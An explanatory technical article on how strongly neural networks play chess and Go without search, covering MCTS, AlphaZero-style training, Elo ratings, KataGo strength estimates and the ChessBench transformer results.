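# Strong Play Without Search: Policy Networks in Chess, Go and Video Games

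## What it means to play a game without search

Game-playing programs have traditionally searched before they move. The program tries out possible moves and replies on an internal copy of the board, judges the resulting positions, and plays the move that came out best. Some neural networks skip the search and choose a move directly from the current position in chess or Go, or from the current screen of a video game. These networks bear on the general question of whether acting well requires predicting the results of one's actions.

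*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports a widespread belief that artificial agents need planning for deep, careful reasoning. Whether this belief is true matters in disputes about AI risk, where some people hold that a system could not pursue a dangerous goal competently without a world model, meaning some way of predicting what follows from an action. Strong play without search looks like a counterexample, but it is one only if the networks that play this way make no such predictions.

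Games are convenient for studying how well a program performs without search, because the rules are exact and the results are clear. With many programs, an experimenter can also turn off the search without changing anything else.

### States, policies, values and models

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards for its actions. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) applies these terms to board games. A state is a position, an action is a move, and the reward at the end of the game is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In video games, players can earn points throughout the game, and designers often discount later points relative to earlier ones.

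A chess diagram does not quite show the full state of a game, because the game is drawn if the same position occurs three times and the diagram does not show how often it has already occurred. AlphaZero, a program built for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, therefore takes the last eight positions and a repetition count as input (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

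A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. A value is the expected result from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state. Both kinds of value depend on how play continues, so a position can be worth +0.8 for a strong player and much less for a weak one. A policy network outputs the action probabilities, and a value network outputs the expected result. AlphaZero has a single network that outputs both.

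A model is anything that predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from a state and an action. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the board, though not of the opponent. An agent playing Atari games is not given such rules, so it has to learn a model if it is to use one. Model-based methods use a given or learned model to work out values and policies, whereas model-free methods learn them from experience alone, by acting and adjusting to the rewards that follow.

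"Search-free" describes only how an agent chooses its moves during play, while "model-free" also describes how it learns. AlphaZero's network with the search switched off is search-free but not model-free, because its training used the rules of the game as a model at every step.

### One move, chosen three ways

Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, shows what search adds with a position that allows the Greek gift, a famous bishop sacrifice. Material is equal and White has perhaps a little more space, so a player who didn't calculate would judge the position "slightly better for White". But White's bishop can capture the pawn on h7, next to the black king. After the king takes the bishop, a white knight moves to g5 with check, and a search through Black's replies shows that White either gives checkmate or wins material.

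In single-pass play, the program feeds the position to the policy network once and plays the legal move with the highest probability. AlphaZero's chess network returns probabilities for 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest. If a network of this kind gives 60% to a quiet developing move, 20% to the bishop sacrifice, and small probabilities to the other moves, the program plays the quiet move. It never generates any position other than the one on the board. A network trained on enough games might still rank the sacrifice first, since the pattern is well known.

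One-ply value play (a ply is a single move by one side) scores every legal move once. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. A network that predicts action values takes the position and a candidate move as input, and the program plays the move with the highest score. With a network that predicts state values, the program must also use the rules to generate the position after each legal move. It then plays the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent, who moves next. A typical chess position has about thirty legal moves, so either method requires about thirty evaluations. If the quiet move scores +0.10 and the sacrifice scores −0.30, because White has just given up a bishop for a pawn, one-ply value play chooses the quiet move too.

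The state-value version already looks ahead by one ply, so the border between search and search-free play is partly a convention. Ruoss and colleagues classify both versions as search-free because neither follows a line of play past the first move and all the skill has to come from the quality of the scores.

Tree search does follow the lines. The kind that matters most here is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced for computer Go in 2006. It builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root. For each move *a* from a position *s* the tree stores three numbers: the prior probability P(s,a) from the policy network, the count N(s,a) of visits so far, and the average value Q(s,a) that those visits returned. The program then runs many simulations, each in four steps:

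1. Select. Starting at the root, follow the most promising move at each position until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expand. Add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. Run the network on it once, which yields priors for the moves available there and a value V for the position.
4. Back up. Return along the path to the root. At every move on it, raise the visit count by one and fold V into the average, so that the new Q is (N·Q + V) / (N + 1), where N is the old count. In a two-player game V changes sign at each ply, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

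"Most promising" in the selection step has an exact meaning. The program picks the move with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Researchers call this rule PUCT. The Q term favours moves that have done well so far. The other term favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom visited. The number c sets the balance between the two terms. Implementations differ. For example, *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) starts c at 2.5 and increases it slowly with the number of visits. It also counts untried moves as losses, which makes the search slower to switch away from the moves it currently favours.

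The Greek gift illustrates the rule. Suppose c is 2, untried moves start with a Q of zero, and the quiet move keeps returning an average of +0.10. The search tries the sacrifice early, gets −0.30, and goes back to the quiet move for a while.

| Simulations so far | Quiet move: visits, Q, total | Sacrifice: visits, Q, total | Next simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9, +0.10, 0.48 | 1, −0.30, 0.33 | quiet move |
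| 14 | 13, +0.10, 0.42 | 1, −0.30, 0.45 | sacrifice |
| 20 | 18, +0.10, 0.38 | 2, −0.20, 0.40 | sacrifice |
| 21 | 18, +0.10, 0.39 | 3, +0.07, 0.52 | sacrifice |

After fourteen simulations the sacrifice still has the worse average, but the search has tried it so rarely that its total is now higher. The fifteenth simulation goes one ply deeper, to the position after the king takes the bishop, and returns −0.10. The twenty-first reaches the knight check, where the network's value jumps to +0.60. From then on most simulations explore the sacrifice, and its average rises as they reach checkmates. A single pass of the network favored the quiet move, but running the same network on later positions produces evidence against it.

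When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the best average. Plaat points out that a high average may come from only a few simulations, while a high visit count implies that the average stayed good over many.

Early MCTS programs had no networks, so they evaluated a position by playing the game out to the end with random or nearly random moves and recording who won. Their selection rule, UCT, also had no prior. It added a move's win rate to C·√(ln n / n_j), where n_j is the number of visits to that move and n is the number of visits to the position it was played from. AlphaZero's search still needs the rules of the game to generate positions and recognise a finished game. MuZero, a later system from the same laboratory, replaces the rules inside the search with a learned model.

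### Four places where prediction can happen

A program that searches predicts consequences explicitly. Without search, prediction may still happen somewhere else, and there are four possibilities to distinguish.

The most obvious time to search is during play, which is usually called *decision-time planning*. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this as using a model directly to improve behaviour while the agent interacts with its environment. Running Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) before a move is a standard case.

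Prediction can also happen inside the network. In a single pass through a large network, each layer works on the output of the layer before, and training could produce layers that represent future moves and use them to choose the present one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines such look-ahead in a chess network, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decodes internal plans from an agent trained without a model of its environment. A world model of this kind is implicit, meaning that the program has no separate part an engineer could query to find out what would happen after a given move.

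A network that plays without search can still depend on search for its training. AlphaZero's network learns to reproduce the choices of its own tree search, and Ruoss and colleagues train theirs on move scores from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches. In both cases, a search looked ahead many millions of times before the network played a game on its own. Hamrick and colleagues separate three uses of search in MuZero: computing better targets for the policy to learn from, generating the games from which the agent learns, and choosing moves at test time. The first two happen during training, and they affect the network even if search is never run again.

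The remaining possibility is that the agent makes no predictions at all. It might learn by trial and error that certain moves tend to work in certain kinds of position, without its weights representing what comes next or why those moves work.

Calling a system search-free means only that it runs no explicit search during play. Its network may still look ahead internally, and its training may have used look-ahead. Strong play alone doesn't establish whether either is true. That requires examining the network's internals or checking how it was trained.

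A value network predicts who is likely to win, but it can do this without predicting any of the moves in between. Whether this counts as predicting consequences is partly a matter of definition. A world model does more, because it has to predict how what happens next depends on the action taken.

### Reading an Elo rating

Most measurements of playing strength use the Elo scale, named after Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who devised it. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

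1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula does not separate wins from draws: over a hundred games, 64 wins and 36 losses amount to the same score as 28 wins and 72 draws.

Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 500 points to the rating of every member of a chess club wouldn't change any prediction about games within the club. If two clubs never play each other and each has a member rated 2000, nobody can tell from the ratings which of the two is stronger. The same is true of computer tournaments, online servers and national federations. Researchers often align their scale with an outside one by fixing the rating of one familiar program, but the two scales may still disagree at other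 ratings.

Even a single website can contain more than one rating pool. Ruoss and colleagues warn that ratings from their own tournament between programs are not directly comparable with ratings on Lichess, a free chess server. They suggest three reasons why a network's Lichess rating against people may differ from its rating against other programs. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape. Most people on the server rarely play programs, so few games connect the two groups. Programs may also punish an occasional tactical slip more reliably than people do. Lichess also rates its chess puzzles, based on how often people solve them, and those ratings use another separate scale.

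Thinking time also matters, because more time strengthens a program that searches but not a single-pass player. The cleanest comparison holds these conditions fixed by testing the same network with and without search in one tournament, against the same opponents.

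## Go networks trained by tree search and how strong they are without it

One Go network has been rated both with and without its search in a single tournament. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program can search only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, winning all five games against the European champion Fan Hui.

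AlphaGo used tree search, but its policy network was a decent player without it. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained the network in two stages, neither of which used tree search. The network first learned to predict expert moves in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, and reached 57% accuracy. It then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training after each game made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to predict expert moves.

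The team then tested the network against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move and held an amateur rank of 2 dan on KGS. The network won 85% of the games without any search, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Earlier networks that only imitated human moves had won 11% against Pachi. The result shows that a network can outplay a search program, but it doesn't show master-level play, because Pachi was far below professional level.

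In AlphaGo's search, the network trained only to imitate human players worked better as a guide than the one also trained on wins, even though it was weaker on its own. Silver, Huang and colleagues presume that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins concentrates on the single best one. The networks that followed AlphaGo were trained to guide a search, not to play alone.

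### The training loop

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and put the search inside the training. AlphaZero later applied nearly the same loop to chess and shogi. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network with weights θ that takes a position and returns move probabilities p and a value v between −1 and +1. The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats five steps:

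1. Search. At every position of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 MCTS simulations, guided by the current network.
2. Record the visits. The program turns the visit counts N into a target policy π, where π(a) is proportional to N(a)^(1/τ). With the temperature τ at 1, π is simply each move's share of the visits.
3. Play on. For the first 30 moves the program draws its move at random in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move. When the game ends, each position in it receives a result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise.
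4. Train. The program samples positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts θ so that p moves toward π and v moves toward z.
5. Promote. The new network plays 400 games against the current best one, both with search. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and guides the next round of searches.

The loop makes progress because the network plays better with search than without it, so there is always a stronger player to copy. Copying that player improves the network, which in turn makes the search stronger. David Wu, who wrote the open-source program KataGo, gives this explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

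Step 4 minimises one quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value prediction. If the network gave a position +0.1 and the player to move won, the error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The result of a single game is a noisy measure of a position's value, but the prediction that minimises squared error over many games is the average result. If the player to move wins 60% of games from similar positions, v should settle near 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

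The second term, −Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over all moves a, is the cross-entropy between the search's policy π and the network's policy p. It is large when the search spent many visits on a move that the network gave little probability, and for a fixed π it is smallest when p equals π. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant c (0.0001). It discourages large weights and so reduces overfitting.

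### One position, before and after

Suppose Black has three reasonable moves. The network prefers a quiet extension along the side. The alternatives are a cut between two white groups and a corner move. The cut looks risky, but several moves later it captures stones. With the constant in the PUCT rule at 2, a search of 1,600 simulations could end like this:

| Move | Network's p | Average value Q | Visits | Target π | p after one large step |
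|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | 0.60 | +0.07 | 320 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Cut | 0.25 | +0.20 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Corner | 0.15 | +0.07 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The cross-entropy starts at 1.24 (using natural logarithms). The network gives each move a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each score is p − π, which is +0.40 for the extension, −0.50 for the cut and +0.10 for the corner. Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy, so the cut's score rises and the other two fall. One step of size 1 gives the probabilities in the last column and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.90. Its minimum is 0.69, reached when p equals π.

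After this step the policy network ranks the cut first, so a single pass is enough to find a move that previously required a search. Real training steps are much smaller and average over 2,048 positions, so no single position changes the network this much. Because all positions share the same weights, raising the cut's probability here also raises the probability of similar cuts in positions the program has never searched.

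With only eight simulations, the visits in this example might have been 5, 2 and 1. These are nearly identical to the prior, so the network would have learned almost nothing from them. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a conflict between training the policy, which needs deep searches, and training the value, which gets only one noisy result per game and would benefit from many quick games. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a quarter of its turns, trains only on those, and uses a much smaller search on the rest. Wu also removes from π most of the visits that the program forced on unlikely moves for exploration, so that the network doesn't learn to imitate the exploration.

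Even a full search produces imperfect training targets. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a chess network searching 600 positions per move chose the same move as it did with a 10,000-visit search only 72.4% of the time.

*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) tested whether a network picks up the habits of the search used to train it. The experimenters trained small Go networks on about 1,300 self-play games, and in some runs they biased the search toward capturing stones and rescuing threatened ones. The networks from the biased runs learned to propose such moves without any search. A network trained without the bias found the right answer in 0.6% of the test positions. All of these networks were very weak players, so the experiment is evidence about the mechanism but doesn't show how much a strong network absorbs.

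### AlphaGo Zero with the search switched off

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, then entered it in a tournament against its predecessors, with five seconds of thinking time per move. They also entered its raw network, which chose each move in a single pass.

| Player | Elo in this tournament |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
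| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol 4–1) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui 5–0) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

The raw network, which chooses each move from a single evaluation, is rated 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, the best search program of two years earlier. That gap gives it an expected score of about 0.37 against AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors and had won every game of its match against a professional.

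The same network with search is rated 2,130 Elo points higher. By the Elo formula, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against it. That exact figure deserves little trust, because nobody has tested it over that many games and a gap this large is estimated by adding up smaller gaps between players of intermediate strength. Still, the network is clearly much stronger with search.

Only a few matches connect this scale to human players, and Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, was far from the top of the game.

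### Building the KataGo estimate

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated a human rating for Latest, their name for KataGo's strongest network at the time, playing without search. They had no games between it and rated professionals, so they built a chain from the best human player down to the network, using the scale of goratings.org, which rates professionals.

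| Link in the chain | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Top human player | 3,845 | goratings.org |
| ELF OpenGo prototype, 80,000 visits | 4,245 | assumed to beat the top human at least 90% of the time |
| ELF OpenGo final version, 80,000 visits | 4,395 | reported as about 150 points stronger |
| Original KataGo network, 80,000 visits | 4,395 | slightly stronger than ELF at 1,600 visits, assumed equal here |
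| Original KataGo network, 1,600 visits | 3,561 | 834 points lower, by extrapolation |
| Latest, no search | 2,738 | 823 points lower, from 27 wins in 3,200 games |

ELF OpenGo is Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. A player rated 2,738 is a weak professional and would win about one game in 600 against the top player, so "professional level" covers a very wide range of strength.

The last link is easy to check. Winning 27 of 3,200 games is a score of 0.0084, or odds of 3,173 to 27 against. The Elo formula converts those odds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(3173/27) = 828 points, close to the 823 that Wang and colleagues report. The five-point difference doesn't matter, because with only 27 wins, chance would allow a true gap anywhere from about 760 to 900.

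The other links depend on assumptions, some of them weaker than this one:

- ELF's superiority over people comes from 20 wins in 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. As Wang and colleagues point out, that record only supports a win rate above 83% with the usual 95% confidence. A rate of 83% is a lead of 277 points instead of 400, which would lower every program in the chain by about 120. On the other hand, the true rate may well be higher than 90%, and then they all go up.
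- The extrapolation from 1,600 to 80,000 visits assumes that strength keeps rising by the same amount with every doubling. There are 5.6 doublings in that range, so an error of 20 points in the slope moves the result by more than 100.
- KataGo and ELF OpenGo have to stay level at 80,000 visits, where nobody compared them.
- Elo differences have to add up across people and programs. The paper's main result is a striking exception to this, since its attacking programs beat KataGo and lose to amateurs.

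KGS rankings provide a more direct check. Bots running a nearly identical KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on the server, and most Europeans ranked near them are in Europe's top 100. These rankings are imperfect evidence because people play less seriously online, some cheat with programs, and anyone can play a bot repeatedly until they find a weakness. Still, they suggest roughly the same level as the chain does. Both lines of evidence in the paper's appendix support at most the level of a weak professional, although one sentence in the body describes the searchless network as competitive with top professionals.

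### What each visit adds

Search raises KataGo's strength quickly. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 8 visits per move, the Latest network rates 3,063 on the goratings.org scale, about 325 points higher than without search and within the world's top 500. They judge it superhuman beyond 128 visits. With 512 visits, it rates 4,500, about 1,762 points higher than without search and more than 600 above the best human.

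Wang and colleagues plot rating against visits on a logarithmic axis and get roughly straight lines, so each doubling of visits adds about the same number of points. On an exactly straight line, going from 512 visits to 262,144 would add as many points as going from 1 to 512.

The published figures show that "roughly" is needed:

| Range of visits | Gain in Elo | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
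| 1 to 8 (Latest) | 325 | 108 |
| 8 to 512 (Latest) | 1,437 | 240 |
| 1,600 to 80,000 (original network, extrapolated) | 834 | 148 |

The slow start may occur because eight visits are too few to overturn the network's first choice very often, as in the example of the cut. AlphaGo Zero can run perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 simulations in five seconds per move, so its gain of 2,130 points from search averages about 150 per doubling of simulations. The gain per doubling also depends on the game and the program. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports about 81 points for its chess network.

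The lines for different KataGo networks have about the same shape, but a better network's line is higher. So training and search can substitute for each other. Latest without search is 823 points below the original KataGo network at 1,600 visits. If each doubling of visits adds 150 to 240 points, the original network would need roughly 35 to 150 visits to match Latest at one visit. But the gap between a network and its own search doesn't close as training continues, because a better network also improves the search.

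The number of visits alone is a poor guide to strength. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an AlphaZero-style program built on a vision transformer, a kind of network from image recognition. Even at 32,768 visits, the program was just short of superhuman.

Part of the gap may come from the training target. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues, about chess, that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. The network learns to match the search's visit counts rather than to win on its own. Its training positions also come from games played with search. Without search, it makes different mistakes, which lead to positions it has seldom seen. The paper proposes training the searchless player on the results of its own games, much as AlphaGo's second training stage did in 2016. If the argument also holds for Go, the ratings of raw AlphaZero-style networks understate how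 well a network of the same size could play in a single pass.

### Newer networks

These ratings are all old now, as is the best-documented online result for a policy network alone. In *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go*, Cazenave (2021) trained networks to predict the moves in a million KataGo games and had the best one play instantly on the KGS Go server. It won 80% of its games and reached a strong 6 dan, compared with the previous best of 5 dan for a policy network there.

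KataGo has changed a good deal since Wang and colleagues tested it. In August 2026 the project began moving its self-play to transformer networks, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The project's rating games use hundreds of playouts per move, so they don't measure how strong the networks are without search. If strength with and without search still rises in parallel, today's networks should be well above 2,738 without search, but that is an inference.

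*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested programs that language models had helped to design against KataGo on the small 9×9 board. The easiest KataGo opponent was the raw network, limited to one visit per move. The best of the programs, a tree search with a heuristic for evaluating positions, won 1.2% of games against it with 100 simulations per move and 9.6% with 1,600. A search guided by a network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning won at most 0.2%. So one evaluation by KataGo's network beats 1,600 simulations by a program with a weaker heuristic about nine times in ten. The programs have no human ratings, so the result doesn't show how strong KataGo's network is relative to human players.

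Tree search is also no longer the only known way to train a strong Go network from scratch. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero with no human games and no search. It has a single network, almost the same in design as AlphaGo Zero's, that gives every move a value Q. The program plays against itself, stores each position, move and following position, and later trains on random samples from this store. Leaving out the discount factor, the target for a move is

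r − Σ π(a′|s′) · (Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′))

Here r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, s′ is the position that actually followed, and the sum is the network's current estimate of how good s′ is for the opponent, who moves next, hence the minus sign. The α term encourages the network to play a variety of moves, and its weight shrinks during training. The network's estimates are useless at first, so Liu and Wang start by training on the final results of games.

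QZero reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's after five months on seven graphics cards. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors just to generate games. QZero learned from what followed its moves, but only in games it had played, and it never tried out a continuation before choosing a move. It shows that a network can learn to play Go well without searching during training, though this doesn't settle whether AlphaZero's training searches should count as foresight by the finished network.

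## Transformers that play chess in a single pass

A chess network can learn from search without playing against itself. To build the ChessBench dataset, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took positions from games between people and used Stockfish to score every legal move. They then trained networks to predict those scores. The networks play without searching, so their strength shows how much of the search's result a network can produce directly.

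The networks are transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer represents each item in a sequence, called a token, as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with information from the others, using weights that the network computes.

### 15.3 billion judgements by Stockfish

ChessBench starts from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023. With duplicates removed, they contain about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion legal moves. Stockfish 16 evaluated each move for 50 milliseconds, a total of about 24 years of computing on one machine.

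Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues convert the scores to winning chances:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 · centipawns))

An equal position gives a win percentage of 50%, a lead of one pawn gives 59%, and a lead of three pawns gives 75%. Every forced checkmate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes.

The network divides the range of this percentage, from 0% to 100%, into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 points wide, and gives a probability to each bin. A lead of one pawn falls in bin 76. The training target also puts some probability on the neighbouring bins, so a prediction that is one bin off is penalised less than one that is fifty bins off. The program scores a move by averaging over the bins, weighted by their probabilities.

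The input is a string of 77 characters that gives the contents of the 64 squares, the side to move, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. It doesn't include earlier positions. The largest network has 270 million parameters in 16 layers, and its training went through the dataset 2.67 times.

### Three prediction targets

Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks of 9 million parameters trained to predict one of three things: the value of a move, the value of a position, or the move Stockfish rates best. Learning to predict only that best move is called behavioural cloning.

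| Target | Evaluations per move played | Rules needed to generate next positions? | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | one per legal move | no | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | one per legal move | yes | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | one | no | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The Elo ratings in each column are relative to the network that predicts the best move, which is set to 0. All three programs also use the rules to list the legal moves. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds every move of the solution.

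A network trained to predict action values and one trained to predict state values play equally well when each learns from 40 million examples. When both learn from the same games, the action-value network plays much better because a position with thirty legal moves supplies thirty action values but only one state value.

Behavioural cloning stays about 250 points behind even with equal data, probably because its training target discards information about every move except the best one. If the best move wins 60% of the time and the second-best 59.5%, the second-best move counts the same as one that loses the queen. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on a full distribution over moves, as AlphaZero does, would close most of the gap.

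The 270M model predicts action values and chooses its moves by one-ply value play, which takes about thirty passes per move rather than one.

### What makes the networks stronger

Depth matters up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed:

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

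A search takes many successive steps, and a deeper network has room for more of them. The results are consistent with the layers carrying out something like a search, but also with any other computation that takes several steps. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, so differences of a few points between single training runs shouldn't be taken too seriously.

More data helps, and larger networks need more of it. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfit: they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 games, they no longer overfit. On the full dataset, going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, and doubling the size from there added another 40.

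The choice of positions matters even more. Opening positions recur often in real games, and when the training data kept those natural frequencies, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

A stronger teacher made little difference. When Stockfish had ten times as long per move, puzzle accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 84.0% at the usual 50 milliseconds. This suggests that the small networks were limited by how well they could copy Stockfish, not by Stockfish's mistakes. Stockfish has since reached version 19, and its developers now train its evaluation on positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

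### The argument against memorisation

Ruoss and colleagues argue that the network could not play well just by storing answers from its 15.3 billion training labels, because chess has far too many positions and nearly every game soon reaches one that nobody has played before. Of the positions in their test games, 14.7% also occur in the training data, mostly from the first few moves. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in their 10,000 puzzles do. The 270M model solves 95.4% of the puzzles, so even if that includes every repeated one, it solves at least 94% of the whole set from starting positions outside its training data.

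This rules out a lookup table, but the network could still be recognising familiar patterns in new positions without calculating what follows. For example, the Greek gift sacrifice works in thousands of positions that differ in irrelevant details, and a network could learn the pattern from some of them and apply it to the rest. The test positions also come from the same kind of games as the training positions, and the 9M model loses about 500 rating points when the pieces start on shuffled squares.

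### Strength with and without search

To compare playing strength, Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs.

| Program | Network evaluations per move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | about 30 | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1 | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | about 30 | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, with search | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
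| Leela (T82), policy only | 1 | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela (T82), value only | about 30 | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela (T82), with search | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | searches | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | searches | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The 270M model is 412 Elo points weaker than its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move. By the Elo formula, the model would score about 9 points in 100 games against the teacher. This setup weakens Stockfish because it must spend equal time on every legal move, including hopeless ones. Stockfish gains another 224 Elo points when it can divide about the same total time freely among the moves.

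Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. That averages about 80 and 66 points per doubling from 1 to 400 simulations, compared with 150 to 240 over most of the range in Go. Each doubling adds less in chess, at least on this scale, but the same network still plays far better with search.

Puzzle scores rank the networks differently from game results. The 270M model solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, yet is 171 Elo points weaker in games. Leela's policy solves far fewer than the 270M model but plays equally well. A puzzle contains a winning tactic by design, while most positions in a game don't, and a player also has to avoid mistakes for the whole game. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, a network trained further on puzzles alone solved more of them but lost 258 Elo points.

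The comparison isn't entirely even. Unlike the 270M model, AlphaZero and Leela receive the earlier positions of the game as input. AlphaZero also trained on 44 million games, compared with 10 million for the 270M model.

### One model, two ratings

In Lichess blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes, the 270M model earned a rating of 2,895 from 174 games against people and 2,299 from 228 games nearly all against other bots. Ruoss and colleagues set the tournament's scale by assigning the model its Lichess rating against bots, so its tournament rating of 2,299 isn't a separate measurement.

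The 270M model is rated 2,895 against people and 2,299 against bots. On a single scale, a player with the first rating would score 97% against a player with the second, so much of the difference must come from the scales themselves. Stockfish, which is far stronger than any person, is rated 2,940 against bots on Lichess with 1.5 seconds per position, only 45 points above the 270M model's rating against people. Stockfish's rating comes from just 42 games, but it is hard to explain unless ratings in the bot pool run well below those in the human pool.

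The rest of the 596-point gap may come from how the model plays. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of national master strength and above to study its games. They described an aggressive style, with many sacrifices that are hard to answer even when they aren't quite correct. People playing blitz often miss the refutation, but engines find it. The model usually lost to bots because of a single tactical blunder. Nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to style and how much to the rating scales.

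### Helpers in deployed play

On Lichess, the model played with two additions that aren't part of the network.

The first deals with draws by repetition. The network's input doesn't include earlier positions, so the network can't detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time. The program uses the rules to check for this and sets the value of such a move to 50%. It checks only the next move, so an opponent can still steer the game toward a forced repetition.

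The second deals with positions that are already won. The top bin starts at 99.2%, equivalent to a lead of about 13 pawns, and includes every forced mate. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore get the same label, and the network has no record of which plan its previous move was part of. It can switch between winning plans until the game ends in a draw. To prevent this, when the five best moves all score above 99%, the program uses Stockfish to confirm that the position is won and plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks first.

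In such games, the network reaches a winning position on its own, and a search engine then plays the final moves, mainly to keep wins from turning into draws. Still, the rating of 2,895 reflects the network and its helpers together. Goldberg (2024) at first called the result "crazy and interesting" but was less impressed after a closer reading. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, an essay with replies from the paper's authors, treats the workarounds as minor, since a player can be very strong without knowing the repetition rule if opponents don't exploit this.

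### Chessformer

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed for chess, which the Leela project uses in its engine. It chooses a move in a true single pass and plays better than the 270M model.

Leela Chess Zero's (Lc0's) earlier networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. In each layer of a convolutional network, a square exchanges information only with its neighbours. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* points out that information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven layers to reach a1, although a bishop covers that distance in one move. In a transformer, any two squares can exchange information in a single layer.

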